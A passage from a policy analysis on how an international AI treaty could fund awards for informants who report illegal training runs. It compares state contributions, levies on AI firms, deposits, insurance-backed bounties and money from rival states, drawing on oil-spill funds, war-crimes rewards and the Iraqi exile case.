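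Suspending a member's vote for arrears is risky in a Council of two, because the other member would then decide everything alone, including whether its rival had broken the agreement. Each government would worry that the other might cause this deliberately, for example by using sanctions to block its payments and then declaring it in arrears. A narrower rule, under which a member in arrears lost only its veto over awards, would be easier to accept.

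### Releasing an award without a vote

A reserve is of little use if the accused government can veto payments from it. The agreement could place the reserve with an independent trustee, such as a bank, and instruct it to pay when a panel certifies that an informant's report is true. The Council would have no say in individual awards. The original text would have to include this rule, because Article III of the draft otherwise lets either government veto the technical body's decisions.

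The panel's members would need protection from the same pressure. If the Council appointed them by consensus, one government could block appointments until the panel had too few members to act. Long terms would help, as would a rule that members stay in office until their successors take over.

The panel should decide only whether the report was accurate, not whether a state had violated the agreement. If inspectors found chips that matched an informant's list, for example, that would be enough to release the award. A finding against the state could lead to sanctions or military action, so an accused government would fight it much harder than a payment of $11.4 million. The government would still resist the payment, since everyone would understand what it implied.

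If the accused government refuses an inspection, the panel may have nothing to certify. Allowing a majority of the Council to approve inspections would not help while there are only two members, because both would still have to agree. The rule could instead be that an inspection goes ahead unless both members object. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every party the right to request one, but their draft also requires consensus.

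The United States and China might not sign without that veto over inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that both must take part and that the agreement has to accommodate their strategic interests. If the two countries insist on the veto, the panel could still accept evidence from outside the site, including documents, satellite images and intelligence from other parties. Some true reports would remain unproven, and their informants would not be paid however much money the fund held.

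### Adding more payers

Having more contributors would make it harder for any one government to leave the fund short of money. If the fund adopted the 10 per cent cap recommended for the investment centre, at least ten states would have to contribute, and neither the United States nor China would owe more than $2.3 million of a $23 million reserve. If both refused to pay, $18.4 million would remain, enough for one award but not two. A target of $28.5 million would leave enough for two.

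Smaller states also have good reasons to contribute. An American or Chinese superintelligence would endanger them, and they are less able to spy on either country. The UN figures suggest that, as a group, they would pay more reliably than the two largest contributors.

Contributing states will probably want some control in return. In the talks on the investment centre, governments discussed whether contributing members would keep enough influence over appointments to its executive committee. Under the MIRI draft, the natural concession would be a seat on the Executive Council, but every new member would gain a veto, which it could use to block inspections. It would be safer to give contributors a role in choosing the panel or the trustee and to leave the Council as it is.

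Other governments may also refuse to make up for a contributor that has stopped paying. NASCO's finance committee was willing to accept voluntary contributions but not to use them to cover arrears, because that would suggest members could stop paying without consequences. An AI treaty body that asked other parties to replace missing American or Chinese money could face the same objection. Agreeing on a larger target at the outset would avoid this objection, because each state would know its share before anyone defaulted.

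The agreement could also charge states according to their conduct. Article X does not specify who pays for a challenge inspection. A state that had hidden an illegal run could owe the cost of the inspection and the award, and a state that had knowingly made a false accusation could owe the cost of the resulting inspection. States should not be charged for honest mistakes, because that would discourage them from raising sincere suspicions. A guilty government might well refuse to pay, so the informant should not have to wait for this money, which could replenish the reserve later.

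## Collecting from AI developers before any breach

An AI agreement could raise award money from developers before anyone is accused of a breach by charging them a levy, holding their deposits or making them buy insurance. Every firm in the industry pays a levy, whether or not it breaks a rule. A firm gets its deposit back unless it commits a breach, so a compliant firm loses only the use of the money for a time. With compulsory insurance, a firm pays a yearly premium, and the insurer must pay the firm's fine if the firm doesn't.

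### How oil companies pay for tanker spills

A levy of this kind already pays for oil spills. When a tanker pollutes a coast, its owner is liable even if nobody on board was at fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and an insurer guarantees that amount. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for a second tier of compensation (IOPC Funds, 2017). The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, which governments manage, collect this money and pay the claims.

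Under the rules in IOPC Funds (2025), anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year must contribute. Governments report who received how much, and an assembly of member states decides the total to collect. Each company then pays the same amount per tonne directly to the fund, so the money doesn't pass through a national treasury.

A general fund covers administration and about the first £4.1 million of compensation for each spill. If a spill costs more, the assembly opens a separate account for it and bills the companies that received oil in the year before the spill. Once it has settled every claim, it returns the balance with interest. After the *Nakhodka* spill of 1997, for example, it collected £78 million and later returned £38.3 million.

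These charges are small for the companies that pay them. The bills due on 1 March 2026 totalled £34.5 million, with £8 million for the general fund and the rest for three spills. A company that received 10 million tonnes of oil in each of the relevant years owed about £236,000. At an assumed price of $70 a barrel, 10 million tonnes of oil is worth about $5 billion.

The companies also pay reliably. The funds received over 97 per cent of the contributions due in 2020 despite the pandemic, according to IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2020* (2021). UN members paid only 76.7 per cent of their regular-budget bills in 2025. One likely reason is that a national court can force a company to pay, but no court can force the United States or China to.

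An AI treaty body should collect money from developers before any breach, rather than bill them afterwards. The first bill for the *Agia Zoni II* oil spill of September 2017 fell due within six months, but the first for the *Bow Jubail* spill of June 2018 came nearly six years after the spill. An informant without a salary cannot wait that long, so the scheme's general fund would have to hold at least one full award. Later bills could refill it.

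### What a levy on AI firms would raise

If AI developers and cloud companies invested $700 billion in a year, a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $70 million, about three times the $23 million reserve for two awards. A rate of about 0.003 per cent would fill the reserve in one year.

Investment may be a poor basis for the charge, though, because the agreement could reduce investment. The MIRI draft would ban the largest training runs, and companies might then cancel many planned data centres. Chips would be a steadier basis, and the draft already requires the treaty body to keep registers of them. If the registers listed 10 million H100s (again an illustration), a charge of $2.30 per chip would fill the reserve. The owner of a 10,000-chip cluster that cost about $310 million would owe $23,000. The owner of sixteen chips would owe $37, which would hardly cover the cost of billing, so the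 charge would need a higher threshold, like the oil funds' 150,000 tonnes.

Hidden chips would escape the charge, but the owners of registered chips could easily cover the full cost of the awards. A government that understated its firms' chip holdings would be a bigger problem. The oil funds rely on governments' reports, which in 2020 covered almost 97 per cent of the oil the funds expected. The AI treaty body could check its bills against its own inspections.

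American firms would probably pay most of a chip levy, and their government might ask for a cap on their share. The oil funds used such a cap in 2006, when an additional fund for states that wanted higher compensation first collected money. Japanese companies received nearly 32 per cent of the oil, but a temporary rule capped Japan's share of the cost at 20 per cent, so they paid a little over half the rate per tonne that others paid. The same cap would distort an AI levy much more. If American firms owned 70 per cent of the registered chips and paid 20 per cent of the cost, everyone else would pay about nine times as much per chip as they did.

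A levy makes honest firms pay for guilty ones, but oil companies already accept a similar arrangement. Shipowners cause the spills, and the companies that receive oil pay much of the cost. Honest AI developers would also benefit from the awards, which make it harder to hide the training of a forbidden model. If a competitor trains one in secret, they lose customers to it and share whatever danger it creates. The treaty body could try to recover each award from the violator and reduce the next year's levy accordingly.

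That reply answers the complaint about fairness but not the one about deterrence. A firm that plans a breach pays the same levy as its honest competitors, so the levy gives it no reason to comply. It would deter breaches only indirectly, by making informants more likely to report them. But like contributions from states, it would give the treaty body no financial interest in a guilty verdict.

### The shipping charge that governments keep postponing

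Governments have found it much harder to agree on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, delegates to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. It would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). A ship whose fuel exceeded the emissions limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

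This charge is not strictly a levy, because a ship within the limits could avoid it. Island states had asked for a true levy, a flat charge on all shipping emissions, and saw the framework as a compromise, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

Governments have not yet adopted even the compromise. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported a global fee, and in October 2025 governments passed a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year. They postponed the decision again on 4 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries backed the core design, including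 the fund, but a handful blocked progress. Talks will resume in April 2027. The earliest possible start is now 2029, and ships might first have to comply in 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*.

The shipping charge is meant to change the fuel that a whole industry burns, which threatens the income of oil producers. An AI levy would raise only a few million dollars a year for awards and would not change how any AI company does business, so the oil spill levy is the closer precedent. But the United States rejects any global carbon levy, and it might also object in principle to an international body taxing American firms, however small the sum. Because the MIRI draft cannot work without the United States, the rate would have to be in the original text, where American negotiators could weigh it against the rest of the agreement.

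The latest shipping proposal would also let companies invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund, and they might even earn a return. AI negotiators should avoid this kind of compromise. Developers could ask for something similar, such as credit for their own safety research, which might be useful but would leave no cash for informants.

### How large a deposit must be

A deposit can do what a levy cannot, because the violator alone loses it. Let G be what a firm gains from a breach, q the chance that the treaty body confirms the breach, and D the deposit. If the firm cares only about money, the deposit deters it when

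q × D > G

In the earlier example of an illegal run worth $200 million, with a 25 per cent chance of confirmation, the deposit must exceed $800 million. A fine would have to exceed $1.9 billion if, after confirmation, there were only a 42 per cent chance that the state imposed it and the firm paid. Awards and deposits also reinforce each other. If awards raised the chance of confirmation to 50 per cent, a deposit of just over $400 million would be enough.

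An honest firm eventually gets its deposit back but earns less on the money in the meantime. If the holder earned 4 per cent and the firm could have earned 10 per cent, a $400 million deposit would cost the firm $24 million a year. A large developer could afford that but a start-up could not, so the rule would protect established companies from competition. A deposit meant only to fund an award could be far smaller. A deposit of $11.4 million would cost the firm about $0.7 million a year, but it would do little to deter a run worth $200 million.

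States could also make deposits, which would be especially useful because no higher authority can collect fines from them. Suppose two states each gain $10 billion if both hold back on AI, and nothing if both race. If one secretly races while the other holds back, the one that races gains $15 billion and the other loses $10 billion. Without deposits, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

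Now suppose each state deposits $12 billion, which it will certainly lose if it races. If the other state holds back, a state gains $3 billion by racing and $10 billion by holding back. If the other state races, a state loses $12 billion by racing too and $10 billion by holding back. Each state therefore does better by holding back whatever the other does, so both hold back and get their deposits back.

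The result depends on how many breaches inspectors catch. If they catch only half, the expected loss from racing is $6 billion. A state that trusts its rival still does better to hold back, with $10 billion rather than $9 billion. A state that expects its rival to cheat does better to cheat as well. To remove the fear of a rival cheating, each deposit would have to exceed $20 billion.

The states also need a reason to pay their deposits. The agreement could take effect only after both states had paid, with the money returned if either failed to pay. Paying would then carry no risk, while refusing would leave both states in the race. This is a useful way to begin an agreement, but it assumes that some deposit would be worth more to each state than winning. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting power over its rivals might give up any deposit to build it first.

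### Who holds a deposit, and who declares it lost

The state where a firm operates should not hold the firm's deposit, because it could quietly give the money back. A trustee in another country would be safer, though that country could freeze the account, much as British sanctions have blocked Russia's payments to the salmon organisation NASCO. Dividing the money among trustees in several countries would reduce that risk. A state's deposit should not be in its own currency, because a government that can print the currency loses little by forfeiting it.

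The Executive Council should not decide whether a deposit is lost, because the United States and China hold vetoes there. Instead, the independent panel suggested for a state-funded reserve could release enough of the deposit to pay the award once it had certified a report. The rest would stay in the account until a separate body decided whether the firm had broken the agreement. A mistake by the panel would then cost the firm only a small part of its deposit.

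The agreement must also specify who gets the remainder. If it went to the treaty body's general budget, the people who judge firms would profit from convicting them. The money could instead stay in a reserve for future awards or go to an unrelated public purpose.

### Hanson's fine-insured bounty

Insurance avoids the need for hundreds of millions of dollars to sit idle. Robin Hanson, an American economist, set out the most ambitious version in Overcoming Bias' *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on his blog. He proposes it for ordinary crime, and it has three parts:

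1. Everyone must hold insurance against legal penalties, covering at least a few million dollars.
2. Courts punish almost every crime with a fine, which the insurer pays if the offender doesn't.
3. Private bounty hunters gather evidence and prosecute, and they receive a bounty for each conviction.

The state still decides what counts as a crime and sets the fine and the bounty. Insurers and clients agree on the rest. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson suggests that a client might accept a curfew, or let the insurer read their emails, in return for a lower premium. A client could also agree to prison or exile if caught. Going without insurance is the only offence for which the state itself might need a punishment other than a fine. Hanson favours private bounty hunters mainly because police officers protect one another, whereas competing hunters would have a reason to expose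 anyone, including other hunters.

The insurer's guarantee would appeal to informants because a poor offender's fine would be as certain to be paid as a rich one's. Hanson suggests that an insurer should remain bound until the client finds another insurer, and that it should pay for crimes that began under its policy, so that it could not avoid paying by dropping a client who came under suspicion.

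Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* examines a problem with the size of the bounty. The fine should equal the harm from a crime divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. The bounty needs only to cover the hunter's costs, so it is normally much smaller, and the insurer can gain by paying the hunter to stay silent. If the fine for an illegal training run were $800 million and the bounty $11.4 million, the insurer could offer the hunter $100 million to destroy the evidence. The insurer would save $700 million, the hunter would earn almost nine times the bounty, and the run would continue.

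Hanson lists several obstacles to such a deal. Another hunter might find the same evidence, and the blackmailer might be bluffing or might come back for more after being paid. He would still ban these deals, along with most contact between hunters and insurers, wherever the fine was much larger than the bounty, for example more than three times as large. In the AI illustration, the fine is seventy times the bounty.

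A ban on contact would stop a hunter who learned of a planned crime from selling a warning to the insurer, so the hunter might wait for the crime and then collect the bounty. Hanson accepts this drawback and relies on insurers to prevent crimes. He would also let the bounty rise with time since the offence, to pay more for difficult cases. For AI that would be a mistake, since an informant could earn more by waiting while a developer finished a dangerous model.

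### Extinction bounties for AI

The website Extinction Bounties proposes a version of Hanson's scheme for technologies that might kill everyone, with AI as the main example. Other crimes would stay under ordinary law. The site's disclaimer describes its proposals as research hypotheses and its author's personal views, and some of its pages are still drafts.

Its most important change is to the bounty. In Extinction Bounties' *The Goal*, whoever first exposes a violation receives the entire fine. The insurer then loses exactly what the bounty hunter gains, so neither can profit from a secret settlement. But an offender can report itself and claim the bounty. *What About Turning Yourself In?*, also from Extinction Bounties, accepts that this might make sense once. A violator who reported first could get its own fine back and leave nothing for an employee who had risked a career.

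Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* estimates the size of the fine by valuing a human life at $10 million and multiplying by 8.2 billion people. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then does $82 billion of expected harm, and dividing by the chance of detection would make the fine larger still. It describes a fine that large as far too big to impose and suggests $1 million instead, which bounty hunters could claim repeatedly, perhaps for each person on each day. For an informant who stands to lose $10 million, a single fine would cover a tenth of the loss, but ten days of fines charged this way on a project with 50 staff would total $500 million.

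Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers would sell mainly to honest clients who feared accidents or false accusations. Insurers would watch their clients closely, and if one lost its cover, bounty hunters would know to investigate it. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* cites aviation as a precedent. Insurers have refused to cover airlines with poor maintenance or training, and the page partly credits this pressure for the improvement in air safety.

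Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes prison as a fallback when an offender cannot pay. It leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory, arguing that software engineers would be careful enough to buy it anyway. Prison might deter breaches, but it would pay the informant nothing. A scheme meant to fund awards needs compulsory insurance, because the people most likely to break the rules are also the most likely to go without it.

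Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* first proposes a treaty under which every member would adopt the scheme. Failing that, a group such as the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could adopt it together, or a single powerful state could enforce it beyond its borders. It acknowledges that risky projects could move to countries without the rules. China, the most likely place for a rival project, is not in the suggested group, which would have no way to make a Chinese laboratory buy insurance.

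### Why insurers might refuse, or keep quiet

A firm that hides 10,000 chips does so on purpose, unlike an airline whose plane crashes. Ordinary liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm, because an insured client would otherwise have little reason to avoid it. An insurer in Hanson's scheme would need the right to recover the fine from its client, but it could not recover the money from a bankrupt start-up.

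Insurers also need a limit on what they might owe. Compensation for a tanker spill is normally limited to 203 million SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about £208 million at the rate IOPC Funds used in December 2025, according to IAPH, the international association of ports. A fine of $1 million per person per day has no limit, and an insurer could hardly set a premium for it with no record of AI treaty breaches to study.

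Insuring only the award would be much easier. If 50 firms each insured an $11.4 million award, and one valid claim arrived every five years across all of them, each firm's expected cost would be about $46,000 a year. The premiums would work like a levy that varied with risk. Insurers might sell these policies, though they would deter breaches less than an $800 million fine would.

Premiums would also reveal how likely an insurer thinks each firm is to be fined. Suppose an insurer estimates that the yearly chance of having to pay an $800 million fine is one in a thousand for one firm and one in twenty for another. Before costs and profit, the yearly premiums would be $0.8 million and $40 million. Anyone who saw the larger figure would have reason to investigate. But a premium that high could also ruin an innocent firm that the insurer had misjudged, or one that kept its methods secret for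 ordinary commercial reasons. Confidential premiums would harm fewer innocent firms, but hunters could not use them to decide which firms to investigate.

An insurer that finds evidence against its client has a reason to hide it, because the insurer would have to pay the fine. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that insurers might prefer not to look, so that hunters could not force them to hand over what they found. In the story on the Extinction Bounties site, an insurer buys documents about a reckless company and does not publish them, and its staff are later rumoured to have sold them back to the founder for much more than they cost. A treaty could require insurers to report suspected breaches and cancel their cover if they did not, but enforcing that rule would require informants inside the insurers.

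Private hunters could also cause trouble for lawful researchers. The Extinction Bounties page on AI laboratories suggests leaving the definition of forbidden work "a little fuzzy". With a million dollars at stake, some hunters would bring doubtful cases against researchers who could not afford to defend themselves, or threaten to sue to get a settlement. The same commenter says this already happens with American disability law, where some lawyers file claims in bulk. Hanson would make hunters liable for the harm they cause and treat faking evidence as a serious crime. A precise rule, such as the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, would help more, because researchers could use computing records to show that a run was below the limit.

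Bounty hunters would also have a reason to break into AI companies' computers for evidence. They could then copy the model, which might be more dangerous than the breach they were investigating. An AI agreement could adopt the insurer's guarantee from Hanson's scheme but not its bounty hunters, and leave investigation to inspectors and insiders.

### The three devices in the five test cases

The table assumes that an independent panel, and not the Council, certifies reports. It shows whether money would be available for an award.

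| Case | Levy | Deposit | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Solvent firm, fined by its own state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. Firm that cannot pay | Yes | If the firm or its cloud provider made a deposit | If the firm had cover |
| C. Government laboratory or protected firm | Yes | If the state made a deposit | Only for a private firm with a foreign insurer |
| D. Breach prevented | If plans count | If plans count | If the policy covers attempts |
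| E. State outside the agreement | If outside evidence counts | No | Only if the laboratory needs cover to sell abroad |

In Case B, a start-up that planned to break the rules would avoid both the deposit and the insurance if it could. The agreement could close this gap by making the owner of the chips responsible for providing one or the other. A cloud company would then have to make a deposit or hold insurance for each large cluster, and could pass the cost on to the customers who rented it. Insurers would ask what those customers were doing, and most start-ups could answer easily.

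Case C is hardest for insurance. The Extinction Bounties site claims that an insurer's guarantee would stop even state actors from escaping through sovereign immunity, which protects governments from foreign courts. That could be true only if the state had bought a policy. A secret government laboratory would not buy one, because the application would reveal its existence. Without a policy, no insurer could make the government pay. A state's deposit would work better because the money would already be abroad. Levy money would also be available, because it would come from firms in many countries, but the guilty government would lose nothing.

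Case D depends on what each device treats as a breach. A technician who reported a planned cluster could receive an award from a levy as soon as the panel confirmed the plan. For a deposit or an insurance policy, the text would have to say that an attempt counts as a breach, and the firm would probably argue that it had changed its mind. Even then, the award should come out of the deposit, and the rest should go back to the firm. If the firm could recover the whole deposit by cancelling, it would have a reason to abandon the project, but its employees would have no financial reason to report it.

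In Case E, a laboratory outside the agreement makes no deposit and needs no insurance unless it wants to sell its services in a member state. Levy money could still pay for a report about it. Firms that obeyed the agreement would then be paying to expose a competitor that had never agreed to it. They would probably resent this less than any other use of their money.

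## Money from rival states and competing firms

Levies and assessed contributions spread the cost of awards over everyone, but some states and firms gain much more than others when a breach comes to light. A rival-funded pool is award money supplied by a state or firm that gains from exposing the accused. Four kinds of payer might offer money voluntarily:

- A rival state could pay the informant directly, probably through an intelligence agency.
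- A rival state could give money to the treaty body and let it choose who receives an award.
- A competing firm could pay, either directly or through the treaty body.
- A donor with no stake in the outcome, such as a charitable foundation, could pay. This is not rival money, but it is just as voluntary.

### Why rivals would pay

In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race, a state that holds back gains $10 billion if its rival also holds back and loses $10 billion if the rival secretly races. A report that stops the secret race in time is therefore worth $20 billion to that state, about 1,750 times the $11.4 million award.

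Competing firms have a weaker motive. Suppose an illegal model would cost 20 competitors a total of $200 million in profit, split evenly. Each would save only $10 million if someone exposed it, so none would pay the award alone, and each would hope the others paid.

A rival state can also pay quickly, because it does not have to wait for a conviction, a fine or a vote by other governments. It could fund awards in Case C, the government laboratory, and Case E, the laboratory outside the agreement, where penalties bring in no money. It would also gladly pay in Case D, since preventing a breach is better for it than learning of one afterwards.

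States already do much of the work of detecting violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. They suggest that a country with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to check on China, because catching China would be in America's interest. An informant programme could run without the accused state's cooperation, but it would lose useful practices such as regular interviews with staff.

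But a rival that gains from a report will not necessarily publish it. It could copy the secret project's methods, quietly sabotage the project, or keep silent to protect its source. If the rival pays the informant directly, the treaty body may never hear of the breach. A gift to the treaty body avoids this problem because the informant reports there first.

### Rewards for finding war criminals

The best precedent for one state funding awards on behalf of an international body comes from criminal tribunals. In January 2001, the United States offered up to $5 million for information leading to the transfer or conviction of people indicted by the UN tribunal for the Rwandan genocide, according to the U.S. State Department's *Rewards Program for International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda* (2001). The U.S. government supplied the money, and the tribunal's judges decided who was guilty.

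The programme later covered other tribunals. It has spent about $8 million on rewards and helped with 25 cases, according to VOA's *Global Criminal Justice Rewards Program*. That is about $320,000 per case. These figures come from Beth Van Schaack, the ambassador who ran the programme, and do not show how many suspects the police would have caught anyway. In May 2008, 13 people indicted over the genocide were still at large, according to the U.S. State Department's *Rewards for Justice War Crimes Program Renews Search for Fugitives* (2008). Six remained on the list after Félicien Kabuga was arrested near Paris in 2020. He had been at large for more than 26 years, and VOA's *U.S. Seeks Accountability for War Crimes* does not attribute his arrest to a tip.

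Under the U.S. Code (2018), money that Congress provides for these rewards stays available until the State Department spends it. This suits rare claims, because the department need not return the money after a year with few of them. But the U.S. Code (2023) leaves payment to the Secretary of State's "sole discretion", so an informant whose tip leads to an arrest has no guarantee of an award.

Two other features of the programme would cause problems in an AI agreement. It pays only for information about foreign nationals, so it would be a poor model for exposing the payer's own breaches. It also excludes people who work for a government, and in Case C those are most of the people who would know about the laboratory.

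Evidence of a secret project is often harder to confirm than a tip about a fugitive, which the police can easily check by going to the address given.

### What the United States bought from Iraqi exiles

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States paid exiles for information about the country's weapons programme, and some of it was false. The Iraqi National Congress, led by Ahmad Chalabi, was a coalition of groups that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The State Department gave its foundation nearly $33 million between March 2000 and September 2003, according to GAO's *Issues Affecting Funding of Iraqi National Congress Support Foundation* (2004). Much of this paid for offices, a newspaper and a television station, and some paid for collecting information about Iraq.

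The State Department doubted the value of the information and stopped paying for it in 2002, and the Defense Department took over. The Defense Department's intelligence agency was paying the INC $335,000 a month when the government ended the payments in May 2004, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Cuts Funding to Iraqi Exiles in INC* (2004). The Independent reported that the agency's review found that defectors introduced by the INC had invented or exaggerated what they knew.

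In *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the Iraqi National Congress (INC) had tried to influence American policy by passing on false information through defectors, according to the newspaper report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. Kerr reports in *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* that two sources linked to the INC contributed to the main American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002. One described a suspected nuclear site that intelligence officials later believed he had never visited.

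The other source was an Iraqi major whose story seemed to confirm that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He passed a lie-detector test. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned its colleagues that he was a fabricator, but analysts overlooked the warning and used his claims in the October estimate. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on him as one of four human sources on the laboratories in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. This account comes from *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019), which summarises the Senate report and is sympathetic to the exiles.

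Orton also gives evidence in the INC's favour. The INC's sources supplied accurate information on Iraq's internal security services and helped American forces avoid bombing hospitals. The best-known fabricator, an engineer code-named Curveball, had no working connection with the INC. A separate commission found that INC sources had little effect on the pre-war assessments. In one passage of its report, the Senate committee found no indication that the sources had lied deliberately, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion about false information. The exiles did not cause the war by themselves, but the case shows how false information can survive when the people buying it have a strong interest in the answer.

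Rockefeller, a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, said in the speech *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* (2006) that American agencies had warned that hostile intelligence services had penetrated the INC. An AI agreement would face a similar risk. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fall out could plant false informants with both.

The INC received its monthly payment whether or not its information proved true. It also kept poor records. According to GAO, the State Department's inspector general questioned $2.2 million of the first $4.3 million in grants and found weak control over cash in the information programme, but no evidence of fraud. Secret payments to informants would be at least as hard to audit.

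### When a false report pays

Suppose someone invents a breach to claim an award. Let q be the chance that the judges accept the false claim, A the award, and F the cost to the fabricator of being caught. A fabricator who cares only about money gains if

q × A > (1 − q) × F

The table uses an illustrative award of $10 million, and puts the cost of being caught at $0.5 million.

| Chance that a false claim succeeds | Expected award | Expected cost | Result for the fabricator |
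|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $200,000 | $490,000 | Loses $290,000 |
| 5 per cent | $500,000 | $475,000 | Gains $25,000 |
| 10 per cent | $1 million | $450,000 | Gains $550,000 |

Lying becomes profitable on average once the chance of success exceeds F ÷ (A + F), or about 4.8 per cent. To deter a fabricator with a 10 per cent chance of success, the penalty for being caught would have to exceed $1.1 million. Many people don't have that much to lose, though the threat of prison might make up the difference. But harsh punishment could also frighten honest informants, because inspectors will fail to confirm some true reports. The treaty should therefore allow punishment only when there is proof that an informant lied, and not merely because a report is unconfirmed.

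An advance payment makes lying much more attractive. If a rival gives a fabricator $500,000 to keep whatever happens, the fabricator profits however small the chance that the judges accept the claim. The INC's monthly payments had the same weakness. An informant may need money for lawyers or travel before anyone can confirm the report, but the treaty body could pay those bills itself instead of handing over cash.

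If invented reports are common, they can produce many false findings even when each one is unlikely to be confirmed. Suppose the treaty body receives five invented reports for each true one, and inspectors confirm 60 per cent of the true ones. If they also confirm 2 per cent of the invented ones, about one in seven confirmed reports is false. If they confirm 10 per cent of the invented ones, the share is 45 per cent.

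### When a rival judges the report

A rival that pays for a report and also judges it will tend to accept more false ones, even if it is honest. Let M be the judge's loss from dismissing a true report and W its loss from accepting a false one. The judge does best to accept a report when the chance that it is true exceeds

W ÷ (W + M)

A neutral judge who considers a missed breach and a false accusation equally bad should accept a report only if it is more likely true than false. A government that expects a rival's secret project to threaten its survival may consider a missed breach nine times as bad as a false accusation. It would then accept any report with more than a 10 per cent chance of being true. Even if the government never lies or bribes anyone, fabricators will learn that it is more likely than a neutral judge to accept their reports.

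A dishonest rival could also coach an informant on what to say, or supply a second informant who seems to confirm the first. Two reports paid for by the same government should therefore never count as independent evidence.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China both investigate breaches and judge them, though each can veto a finding against itself. A smaller country outside the Council has no veto, so a false report could lead to a finding against it if both powers wanted to stop its AI project. Article XII also lets a party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", and the Council reviews them only for compliance with the article. A false report paid for by a rival could therefore lead to the sabotage or bombing of an innocent laboratory before anyone else examined the evidence.

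A competing firm could also create a breach itself. At the speed that Scher and colleagues estimate, a thousand H100s would pass the draft's 10²² FLOP threshold for approval in less than three hours. An engineer secretly working for a competitor could start an unapproved run overnight and report it in the morning. Before paying an award, the panel should ask who ordered the run and whether the informant helped start it. A competitor might also gain from a failed accusation if the inspection delayed the rival's work or frightened the rival's customers.

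### The objection that awards buy defectors

Scher and colleagues warn that offering money "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". This warning is most convincing when a rival state provides the money. A Chinese engineer who took $11.4 million from the United States for reporting a Chinese laboratory would look very much like a spy, whatever the engineer's motives.

One reply is that a state that joins the agreement has promised to obey it and to protect people who report breaches, so an engineer who reports a secret project is helping to enforce their own country's promise. The MIRI draft protects people who report to "a Party" as well as those who use the treaty body's channels, so it already covers a citizen who goes to a foreign government. It also offers them asylum, which some informants may value more than money.

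These replies are stronger legally than politically. A government can accept that its citizens may report a breach and still refuse to let a rival pay for the report. The asylum precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not help much, because they include a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their families. Such laws treated defectors as gains for one side of the Cold War.

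Governments that expected rivals to recruit their AI researchers would also watch those researchers more closely and restrict their travel. Article IX of the draft lets the United States and China interview researchers, and lets the researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. If every interview might be an attempt at recruitment, the home state would probably insist on attending, and few researchers would admit anything in front of their own government's officials.

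Money from an international fund to which the informant's own country has contributed should cause less offence than money from a rival state. A government that regards any such payment as treason would still object, but it would probably also object to the draft's promise of asylum, so leaving out awards might not win its consent.

### Espionage and trade-secret law

A payment from a foreign government can change the crime an informant is accused of. Many countries punish the disclosure of secrets more severely when it benefits a foreign state, and the American Economic Espionage Act of 1996 does so for trade secrets. Article X of the MIRI draft protects good-faith informants from prosecution, but it also requires the treaty body to protect state and commercial secrets. The draft does not specify how to treat someone who reveals both a breach and a secret.

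The informant could reduce this risk by reporting only what inspectors need, such as the address of a data centre, the number of chips and the dates of a training run. Inspectors would rarely need the model or its training code, which a rival state or competing firm would want and might pay extra for. The treaty body should therefore pay one fixed award for a confirmed breach, and nothing more for additional documents.

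In Case E, the informant's state has not joined the agreement, so Article X does not bind it. A rival's money would be available, but the informant could still face prosecution at home. Unless the informant could leave with their family, the award might have to be very large.

### Unequal purses and retaliation in kind

Rich states could afford many more awards than poor ones. The United States and China could each pay $11.4 million with almost no effect on their budgets, while a small country that feared both might struggle to fund one award. The same award would also matter more to people with lower pay. $11.4 million is 190 years' pay for an engineer who earns $60,000 a year, but less than eight years' worth of stock for an employee who receives OpenAI's average stock compensation of $1.5 million a year. A pool that offered everyone the same amount would therefore attract more reports,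 true and false, from places where salaries are low. Basing awards on the informant's recent pay would reduce this imbalance.

An accused government can also pay its researchers to stay loyal. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast, the American programme that employed German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. A state with 50 people on a secret project could give each of them an extra $1 million a year. The total of $50 million a year would be a small expense for a project that the state expected to decide its future.

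If one state paid for reports about another, the other would probably do the same. This could be useful, since each would have more reason to obey the agreement. But each could also send the other false informants, either to discredit its rival by provoking a mistaken accusation or to learn what evidence the rival would believe.

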